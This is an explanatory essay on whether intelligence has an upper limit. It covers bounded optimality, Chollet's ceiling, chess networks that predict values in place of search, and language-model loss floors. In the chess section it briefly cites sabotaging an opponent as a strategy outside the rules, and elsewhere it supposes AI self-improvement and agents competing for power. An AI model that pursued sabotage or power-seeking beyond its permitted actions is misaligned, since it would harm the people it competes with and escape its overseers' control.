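The theorem doesn't show that prediction is enough for general competence. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed for prediction, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is sufficient, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience, but someone or something still has to compute that policy.

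## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

The definition of AIXI leaves out how much computation thinking requires. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) had already proposed that AI researchers should aim for bounded optimality, which takes that computation into account.

### From the best move to the best program

*Perfect rationality*, the classical standard in economics and philosophy, requires an agent's actions to always be optimal given what it has observed so far. Because the agent has to act well at every instant and working out the best action takes time, Russell and Subramanian conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists in any non-trivial environment.

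They use tournament chess to illustrate the problem. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, so it would run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian use the term *calculative rationality* for programs like this, which eventually give the answer that would have been right when they started computing. AI researchers usually designed such programs and then tried to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but did not claim to prove, that these programs were poor starting points.

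A program could instead choose what to compute. *Metalevel rationality* means picking, for each decision, the calculations that lead to the best action, taking into account the time and computing power they use. I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine, described a similar idea in 1971. But choosing calculations is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than the original decision. Simple versions help, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, but we have no reason to think they are the best available.

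*Bounded optimality* applies to the whole program instead of to each move or calculation:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

- $M$ is the machine, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run.
- $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability.
- $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of what happens when machine $M$ runs program $l$ in those environments.

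The formula for perfect rationality is much the same, but it maximises over every possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on the machine could carry out in time.

Some program always meets the new standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs must be the best. In an interview transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise says that for a fixed amount of computation and any given notion of "best", there is a best program. He thinks an optimal way to behave exists even without that limit, but that finding it would probably involve simulating every universe the agent might be in, which would be far too slow for any physical machine.

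### An agent with a deadline

Russell and Subramanian work through a small example with three decision rules. Each rule has a quality, which is the expected reward from following its advice, and a running time:

- The quick rule has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- The medium rule has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- The slow rule has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it arrives, the agent receives a signal and follows the best advice it has so far. If no rule has finished, the agent gets nothing.

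Suppose the agent runs all three rules in order. The quick rule finishes after 2 seconds and the medium rule after 7, but the slow rule would need until the 14th second and never finishes. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30% chance of falling later, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of every other sensible program, on this machine and on one four times as fast:

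| Program | Original machine | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Medium, then slow | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Russell and Subramanian give "quick, then medium" as a bounded-optimal program for the original machine, though the medium rule alone does equally well. The slow rule alone gives the best advice but is a worse choice on that machine because it usually misses the deadline. On the faster machine, the slow rule alone is one of the best programs.

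The ties arise because every rule happens to gain 0.1 of quality per second. If the quick rule had a quality of 0.3, running it before the medium rule would be worth 0.30, more than any single rule is worth. A quick first answer is valuable when extra thinking brings diminishing returns.

Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulated mail sorter, which had to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrived. They had 40 neural networks to choose from. Slower networks were more accurate, but the gains in accuracy shrank as the networks got slower. The best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network at the ideal pace of six letters a minute, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

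Sequences help only because the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian prove that an agent that knows the deadline can do no better than run the best rule that will finish in time. If each second of thought reduces the value of the outcome by a fixed amount, as in the umbrella example, the agent should run the rule with the highest quality after that reduction.

### Optimal up to a constant factor

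Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster chip can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* meets it if there is some factor *k* such that, on a machine *k* times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program *l′* does on the original machine:

$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})\quad\text{for every } l' \text{ and every } n>n_0$$

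Here *n* measures the environment's complexity, and *V** is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity. The same *k* has to work for every environment above some complexity *n*₀. Computer scientists allow a similar constant factor when they compare algorithms, because they care more about how running time grows with the size of a problem than about the speed of a particular computer.

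With this allowance, a designer can build one program without knowing the deadlines in advance. Russell and Subramanian's "universal" program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8, and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing, runs the quick rule twice, and then runs the slow rule. On the original machine, the slow rule would finish after 11 seconds, which is too late, so the universal program is worth only 0.16.

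On a machine four times as fast, the quick rule finishes after half a second and the slow rule after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the universal program's answer is at least as good as that of the best program on the original machine, and its expected value is 0.55 instead of 0.25. A fourfold speed-up is always enough for this construction, because doubling overshoots the actual deadline by at most a factor of two and the earlier attempts together take less time than the last one. Any speed-up that the component programs need is additional.

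A designer can therefore pay for faster hardware instead of studying the deadlines. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a fourfold speed-up at the same price takes about three and a half years. The looser standard should also help with larger systems, because designers can build the parts separately and then decide how to divide the time between them.

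The weakness of the looser standard is that *k* can be any size. Even the exhaustive chess program would meet it against a perfect opponent, with a *k* of about 10^50. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met it "unless *k* were enormous", so applying the definition takes some practical judgement.

### The cost of finding the program

Bounded optimality accounts for the time a program spends computing, but not the work of finding the program. For the mail sorter, this work is small. Even with the 40 networks ordered by quality, a designer has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences to choose from. Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best one in roughly 1.3 million steps by building the best long sequences out of shorter ones.

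Most programs don't have such a convenient structure, and nobody could test every program that fits in 8 megabytes. Including the resources used in the search in the definition would bring back the difficulty with metalevel rationality, since the designer would have to work out how much searching was worthwhile.

Russell and Subramanian expected designers to use learning for much of this work. They prove that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within ε_q of the truth, then the program probably falls short of the optimum by no more than ε + 2ε_q. With errors of 0.01 and 0.005, the shortfall would probably be at most 0.02. The second error counts twice because the designer might overestimate the program they choose and underestimate a better one. The result covers only sequences of rules whose running times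 and deadlines the designer already knows.

AI developers have probably been a long way from the optimum. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. This trend doesn't show how much further improvement is possible, though.

### When working something out takes time

Perfect rationality also assumes *logical omniscience*, knowing every logical and mathematical consequence of what one knows. Real reasoners don't have this. Someone with one second to decide whether 2,021 is prime might reasonably give it a 50% chance, even though it is 43 × 47. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that probability estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey the laws of probability. Those laws require logically equivalent statements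 to have the same probability, but discovering that two statements are equivalent takes computation.

Limits on computation complicate the idea of a near-perfect predictor. Suppose someone asks for the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Mathematics determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited computation would have a log loss of zero. A real machine could probably do no better than give each digit a 10% chance, for a loss of 3.3 bits. If "near-perfect" means close to the best prediction the available evidence allows, that machine would fall far short, even though a better one might be physically impossible. A predictor would need unlimited computation to be near-perfect on every question, but not to be near-perfect on only the questions that a feasible calculation can answer.

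Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) is a theory of choice that doesn't assume logical omniscience. Roughly, their agent tests every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and never stops testing any of them. It follows the hypotheses that predict high rewards and turn out to be right.

For example, suppose an agent can either take a sure 0.6 each day or bet on a remote digit of pi, a different one each time, and win 1 if the digit is even. If a hypothesis recommends betting every day and predicts an average reward of 0.9, the agent will get only about 0.5 by following it and will stop relying on it. A hypothesis that recommends taking the sure 0.6 will predict its reward correctly. If some efficient method could predict the digits, a hypothesis using that method could correctly predict an average reward of about 0.8, since the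 agent would win 1 on half the days and take the 0.6 on the others. The agent would eventually follow that hypothesis.

Unlike a designer looking for a bounded-optimal program, this agent doesn't need to start with the right probabilities for its environment. But a guarantee that it will test something infinitely often doesn't establish how well it will perform by next year. *ARCHES* similarly criticizes logical induction, an earlier theory of how a limited reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical claims. The theory gives no upper limit on what such a reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs. Endless testing can also be dangerous, as with the fuse in the two-button machine.

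Limits on computation can even leave two agents better off when they deal with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When they play a known, fixed number of rounds, unlimited players betray each other throughout, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that mostly cooperative play can be stable if both players have limited memory.

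### What this implies for advanced AI

Even the best possible program for a pocket calculator would do very little, because the calculator's chip is slow and its memory is tiny. A superintelligence doesn't have to run the best program for its machine. It only has to beat people, or match them where nobody could do better, and a wasteful program on a huge computer might do that. In the deadline example, the wasteful universal program on the faster machine scores more than twice as much as the optimal program on the slower one.

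Once a program is optimal, its owner can improve the results only by changing something else. In the deadline example, the best program on the original machine scores 0.25. There are several ways to raise that:

- A machine four times as fast would raise the score to 0.58.
- Knowing in advance when each deadline will fall would raise it to 0.37, because the agent could pick the best rule that fits.
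- The power to delay every deadline by two seconds would raise it to 0.35.

This puts a limit on one kind of intelligence explosion. An AI that could improve itself only by rewriting its own software would eventually run out of improvements. To improve further, it would need better hardware, more information or new ways of acting. The argument doesn't show where that limit lies, and it could be far beyond human ability.

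The same reasoning applies to the human mind. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) proposed *computational rationality*, which explains human behaviour as the output of the best program for the mind's limited machinery. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) used the term more broadly, for an approach shared by AI, psychology and neuroscience to making good decisions when computation uses time and other resources. *Humans: Doing More with Less*, a talk published by the website Edge, describes a closely related approach called resource rationality. If these researchers are right, some of what looks like human error is a sensible way to save effort. But even if people run the best program for a human brain, a different machine could outperform them.

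### Chollet's upper limit

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, thinks intelligence has an upper limit. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* defines intelligence as a "conversion ratio" between the information a system has, from experience or built-in knowledge, and the range of new situations it can handle. If two systems can handle the same range, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet says this ratio has an "optimality bound", so increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. By Towell's account, Chollet believes people are already close to the limit and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory by using tools.

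Chollet is probably right that the ratio has a limit, because a given amount of evidence can support only so many conclusions. It is harder to show that people are near that limit. Towell cites the ARC puzzles as evidence, since people score about 85% and AI systems scored much less when he wrote. But *Deep Learning with Python* reports that OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on the original puzzles in late 2024, at more than $20,000 per puzzle. By July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, in results verified by the ARC Prize Foundation. These scores don't prove that AI systems have a better conversion ratio, because the systems learn from far more text than any person could read.

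Towell's own objections vary in strength. He argues that human intelligence is near-optimal only for the problems our ancestors faced, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no algorithm is best across all possible problems. But the theorem weights all possible problems equally, including countless ones with no pattern to learn, so it shows little about the problems people actually meet.

Towell's point about working memory is stronger. A notebook can store 500 facts, but its owner can still think about only a handful at once. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among thousands of components, a problem people had failed to solve for decades. AlphaFold shows that a machine can find patterns that people can't, but it doesn't show that working memory was the obstacle. Chollet could also reply that AlphaFold is one of people's tools,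 since people built it. The 2010 cut-off in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence rules out that kind of reply.

More importantly, a system can become more capable even if its conversion ratio has reached its limit. If two systems learn equally efficiently but one thinks a thousand times faster, the faster one can do a year of the other's thinking in under nine hours. A system can also learn from more experience, and its owner can copy it, whereas no tool lets human experts copy themselves. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends in hardware, spending and algorithms continued for ten years, developers could run about 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today. They stress that such forecasts are very uncertain.

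*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that AI may run into bottlenecks, but argues that there is no reason to expect them to stop AI near the human level, since brains have biological limits that computers don't share. It adds that people far surpass chimpanzees even though human intelligence is also limited.

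## Board games: perfect play, and predicting values in place of search

Nobody can compute the upper limit that Chollet believes in, so it is hard to say how far below it people are. Board games are simpler because their upper limit is perfect play, which people have worked out exactly for some games and can define but not reach in chess.

### Games with a ceiling

Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but perfect play in checkers is much harder to work out. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had run almost continuously since 1989 to produce the proof. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and Schaeffer's team rated it roughly a million times more complex than Connect Four.

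According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Schaeffer's program had surpassed human players more than a decade before the proof. The later step to perfect play probably made little difference against human opponents.

Chess has a best strategy too. The exhaustive search that Russell and Subramanian ruled out as too slow would find it by working backwards from the end of every line of play, assuming both sides make their best moves (minimax). Complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with at most seven pieces, and a game starts with 32. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He adds that it is easy to design a game that even a computer made from the whole accessible universe could not play perfectly.

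Unlike the umbrella example, chess has no hidden information, so "optimal given information" and omniscience are the same, and real players fall short only because they lack computation. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that even Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess program, doesn't compute all the consequences of the rules.

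### Hutter's argument about the top of the scale

Hutter uses these games to ask whether intelligence could explode if it has an upper limit. It could not in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, because players at the limit could get faster but not better. In a world of chess, programs could keep getting closer to the limit without ever reaching it.

A change of scale can make this progress look infinite. Suppose perfect play scores *I* = 1. If we measure programs by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. The new score goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1, but the programs still play the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

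Chess players already use a scale rather like this. In the Elo rating system, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of *S* per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½:

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S}$$

A player who scores 90% against an opponent is 382 Elo rating points ahead, and the lead grows to 798 points at 99% and 1,200 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds about 400 rating points but raises the score by less than one percentage point.

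*PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692. By the formula, the original would score less than half a point in a 100-game match against Stockfish 18. If Stockfish gained another 400 points, its expected score against the original would rise only from 99.6% to 99.96%. Rising ratings are therefore not evidence that chess lacks a ceiling. They do suggest that the ceiling is well above the best human play, since programs have kept improving in the almost three decades since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

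Hutter also worries about the opposite mistake, dismissing a gain because it is small. In a society of agents near the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, a tiny advantage might still decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race. He admits that the analogy is weak, but some arithmetic supports the point. A player who wins 51% of games (with no draws) has almost no advantage in a single game, but wins a match of 10,000 games about 98% of the time. If the winner takes everything, the extra 1% matters a great deal. Extra skill doesn't help against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, who never loses however long the match is.

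The ceiling also applies only to the game. Arbital's example is sabotaging the opponent, a better strategy that isn't a move on the board. Hutter likewise calls the real world vastly richer than chess. He doubts that people are near the top of its scale, though he says he can't rule it out.

### Chess without search

A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. With perfect estimates it would hardly need to search, because it could evaluate each legal move and play the best one.

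Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well predicted values can replace search in chess. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. During a game, the network predicts a value for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest value without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

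The network couldn't have relied on memorised games, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs, though, its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the Stockfish setting it learned from. A gap of that size means the network would score about 8% of the points in games against that setting.

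Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between the two ratings. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. And programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the common label "grandmaster-level" for networks like this one. Online ratings are well above those of equally strong players in face-to-face tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The only reported result outside fast online games is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where a similar network beat one person rated above 2100 by 5–0.

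The 2024 network had two other weaknesses. Its only input was the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would cause a draw by repeating a position for the third time. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It rated a checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five equally, as a 100% chance of winning, so it sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network gave all five at least a 99% chance of winning, which meant the "searchless" player used a little search.

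The network also relied on a lot of search done before it played any games, when Stockfish labelled its training data. The labelling took the equivalent of 24 years on a single processor.

Newer networks predict better with less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that the program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Its design takes account of how pieces move around the board. The network predicts both who will win and which moves a search would favour. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, Leela's networks learn the second part from counts of how often the search visited each move. Monroe and colleagues set their rating scale so that the 2024 network kept its 2299, which allows a rough comparison:

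| Program | Search during the game | Rating against programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2299 |
| Monroe and colleagues' network, playing the move it predicts a search would favour | None | 2374 |
| The same network, comparing the predicted result of each move | None | 2466 |
| Stockfish 16, a twentieth of a second per legal move | Yes | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 |

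The version rated 2374 evaluates each position once and needs about a fiftieth of the 2024 network's computation. But better prediction has not made search unnecessary. When Monroe and colleagues put their network inside Leela's full search, Leela gained more than 100 points, and versions of Leela using such networks finished ahead of Stockfish in three computer tournaments.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured how much search adds to one fixed network. On the project's own rating scale, the network's rating was 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. Returns diminished as search increased. The last tenfold increase added only 137 points, though that is still enough for the version with more search to score about 69% against the version with less.

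### How much small errors can cost

These results raise the question of how much a player can lose by trusting a predictor whose estimates are always close to the truth.

Let *q*(*a*) be the true chance of winning after move *a*, against a given opponent and with the best possible play afterwards. Suppose that every prediction $\hat q(a)$ is within *e* of the truth. Call the best move *a\** and the move with the highest prediction *â*. Then

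$$q(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat q(\hat a)-e\ \ge\ \hat q(a^*)-e\ \ge\ q(a^*)-2e$$

The first step holds because the prediction for the chosen move is at most *e* too high. The second holds because the chosen move has the highest prediction, and the third because the prediction for the best move is at most *e* too low. The chosen move is therefore worth at most 2*e* less than the best move. For example, if *e* is 0.01, the predictions could be 0.590 for a move worth 0.600 and 0.591 for a move worth 0.581. The player would choose the second move and lose 0.019.

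The losses from separate moves add up. The opponent's replies add nothing on average, because *q* already accounts for them. Over 40 moves, an error of 0.01 in *q* can therefore lower the player's chance of winning by up to 40 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.8. If perfect play would win 90% of the time, the player is guaranteed only a 10% chance of winning.

This guarantee depends on what *q* measures. If *q* were the result with perfect play by both sides, it could only be 0, ½ or 1. A predictor whose errors were always below ¼ would then never rank a worse move above a better one, so one with an error of 0.01 would play perfectly. The larger bound matters when *q* is the chance of winning against an opponent who makes mistakes, because the chances for two moves can differ by any amount.

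Actual play is usually much better than the worst case. In the worst case, 40 times in a row, the best move looks as bad as possible and a move almost exactly 2*e* worse looks as good as possible. The player would never choose a move more than 2*e* worse than the best one, and choosing a move closer to the best loses less.

Suppose the player chooses between two moves each time, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and evenly spread between −0.01 and +0.01. The average loss is largest when the moves' true values differ by 0.0067. The player then chooses the wrong move 22% of the time and loses 0.0015 on average. Even if all 40 decisions had this gap, the average total loss would be about 0.06 rather than 0.8.

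If a network overrates every move in a position by 0.01, the order of the moves stays the same, so the shared error does not affect which move it picks. Errors also matter less in the many positions that have only one sensible move or are so one-sided that the choice hardly matters. They do more harm when there are more candidate moves, because the move with the highest prediction is more likely to be one that the network overrates.

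Real networks' errors aren't always small, and a low average error guarantees much less than an error that is always low. Suppose a network is exactly right in 49 positions out of 50 and wrong by 0.5 in the other. Its average error is only 0.01, but 55% of 40-move games will contain at least one position where it could make a terrible mistake. A strong opponent may even steer towards such positions.

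Which positions go into the average also matters. Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of the Leela network only on puzzles, which are positions with a winning move to find. Its accuracy on a separate set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 260 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. It had become better at puzzles but worse at the ordinary positions that make up most of a game.

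The network's mistakes are also concentrated in positions that require long calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original on forced checkmates of different lengths, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the checkmate available:

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The five-move puzzles are harder only partly because they give the network more chances to make a mistake. After a correct first move, a five-move checkmate becomes a four-move one, which the network solves about 77% of the time. Its 58% success rate on five-move puzzles therefore implies that it finds the first move only about 75% of the time. This estimate is rough because the puzzles in each group are different.

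This pattern helps to explain why search is so useful. Later positions are often easier to judge, so search can replace one hard prediction with many easier ones. For example, a program that looks four moves ahead in a five-move checkmate only has to recognise a checkmate in one, which the network almost never misses. If a predictor's errors were equally large everywhere, looking ahead would not improve the guarantee, because the values carried back from later positions could be off by just as much.

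### Outplaying the players in the data

Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from a much stronger player. What happens if a network learns from weak ones?

A network that accurately predicts human players' moves, and plays what it predicts, will play as badly as they do. Monroe and colleagues also built a network to predict human moves. It takes the players' ratings into account and predicts the next move correctly 57.1% of the time. A perfect version would reproduce a beginner's blunders as often as the beginner makes them.

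Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a way to do better. They trained networks to predict the next move in Lichess games by players rated only up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the networks the games as text, without the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The researchers then varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how a network chooses from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it considers most likely.

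At a temperature near 0, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than that of any player they learned from.

The improvement comes from a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in some position six out of ten players find the right move, and the other four each make a different mistake. A network that copies them faithfully plays the right move 60% of the time, while a network that always chooses the most common move plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, faithful copying cannot beat the best player in the data, because it only produces an average of all the players.

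The vote fails when too many players make the same mistake. If four players find the right move and six choose the same wrong one, the network will always choose the wrong one. This may be why the third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that random slips alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the stronger group, which fits this explanation. The explanation is plausible but not well established, because they had only three groups to compare.

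Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player can play reasonably well for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so removing a few blunders helps a lot.

In a follow-up study, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways that a model could outdo its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. They distinguish three ways for the model to do better than any single expert:

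- *Denoising* is the majority vote. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered.
- *Selection* works even when most experts share a misconception, provided that people write mainly about what they know. The model then sees more text from those who are right.
- *Generalization* combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For this, the knowledge must have a common structure that is simpler to learn than a long list of separate answers.

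Of the three, only generalization produces an answer that was not already in the data. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their chess results as "just denoising of errors" and not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Chess programs can also surpass their teachers by using search to produce better training data. Leela began with an untrained network. The network guided a search, the search found better moves than the network could alone, and the network then learned to predict the search's results. Repeating this many times made the network far stronger without any human games to copy.

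Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a finished Leela network by self-play without search, and their best version gained only about 17 points. This is not a fair test of self-play without search, since the network was already very strong and they trained it for only 2,000 steps. But the original network was strong because it had learned to predict the results of search.

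## Language models: how far predicting human text can go

Zhang and colleagues' chess networks were given games as text and predicted the next move. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also starts by learning to predict text, but its text comes from much of the internet. How intelligent would a model have to be to predict that text almost perfectly, and how intelligent would its own writing look?

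### The floor under the loss

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are short words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. After each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Most reasonable phrases are too rare for these probabilities to come from counting how often people have written each continuation, so the model has to generalise from other text. When Williamson wrote, for example, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna". The model learns to generalise through training, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its average log loss.

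That average has two parts:

$$H(p,q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here *p* is the probabilities with which people actually continue the text, and *q* is the model's probabilities. The first part is the *entropy* of the text, the uncertainty that no model can remove. The second part is the extra loss from using *q* instead of *p*, which a better model could remove. If people follow some opening with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.69 nats, so its extra loss is 0.08.

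Nobody knows *p* for real text, so researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69 nats per token and took it to be the entropy of natural text.

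That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the formula and found a floor of 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed. A loss of 1.82 nats is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens every time.

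The correction changes how far a real model seems to be from perfection. Chinchilla, the best-known model from the 2022 paper, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The two fits give:

| Nats per token | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's gap | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

Later work casts doubt on treating any fitted floor as a fact about language. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a higher floor for diffusion models, which typically fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The entropy of a text doesn't depend on which model predicts it, so a fitted floor can include the limitations of a type of model or of the way researchers measure its loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the 2022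 formula's predictions got worse as it extrapolated to larger training runs, and estimating the floor requires extrapolating furthest of all.

### What the last fractions of a nat contain

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the last small reductions in loss are the hardest to achieve. A model first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then which subjects go together, and its loss falls quickly. The predictions it still gets wrong depend on things like following an argument or keeping track of a plot. Gwern claims that a model can get these right only by doing something equivalent to the reasoning involved.

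This reasoning would have little effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand of a detective story depends on working out who the murderer is, and better reasoning raises the probability of the right name from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022 nats. Williamson gives a real example, a proof from a geometry textbook with one symbol hidden. Any mathematician can see that the symbol must stand for a point, but only someone who has read the previous page and understands the geometry can be nearly certain which point.

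Learning trivia can lower the loss just as much as learning to reason, which weakens the argument. Raising the probability of an obscure king's birth year from 10% to 90% also lowers the loss on that prediction by 2.2 nats. We can't tell from a lower average loss whether a model has learned to reason better or has memorised more birth years.

Hoffmann and colleagues' results provide some evidence for both views. Chinchilla took as much computation to train as an older model, Gopher, but its log loss on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 0.08 nats lower, though some of that difference may be due to articles that were also in its larger training set. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, so a small improvement in prediction came with a large improvement in exam results. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics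 and formal logic, where better reasoning should have helped most. Four subjects are not much evidence, and the hardest reasoning may only come when a model's predictions are much closer to perfect than Chinchilla's.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing could become more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

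The clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A computer can write a line with two 500-digit primes in a fraction of a second by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A predictor is given the product first, so it has to factor a thousand-digit number, which is far beyond any known method on existing computers. If it can't, its loss on the first prime will be more than 1,600 bits. As with the distant digit of pi, unlimited computation would reduce that loss to zero, provided the smaller prime always comes first. If the line gave the primes first, an ordinary computer could predict the product perfectly.

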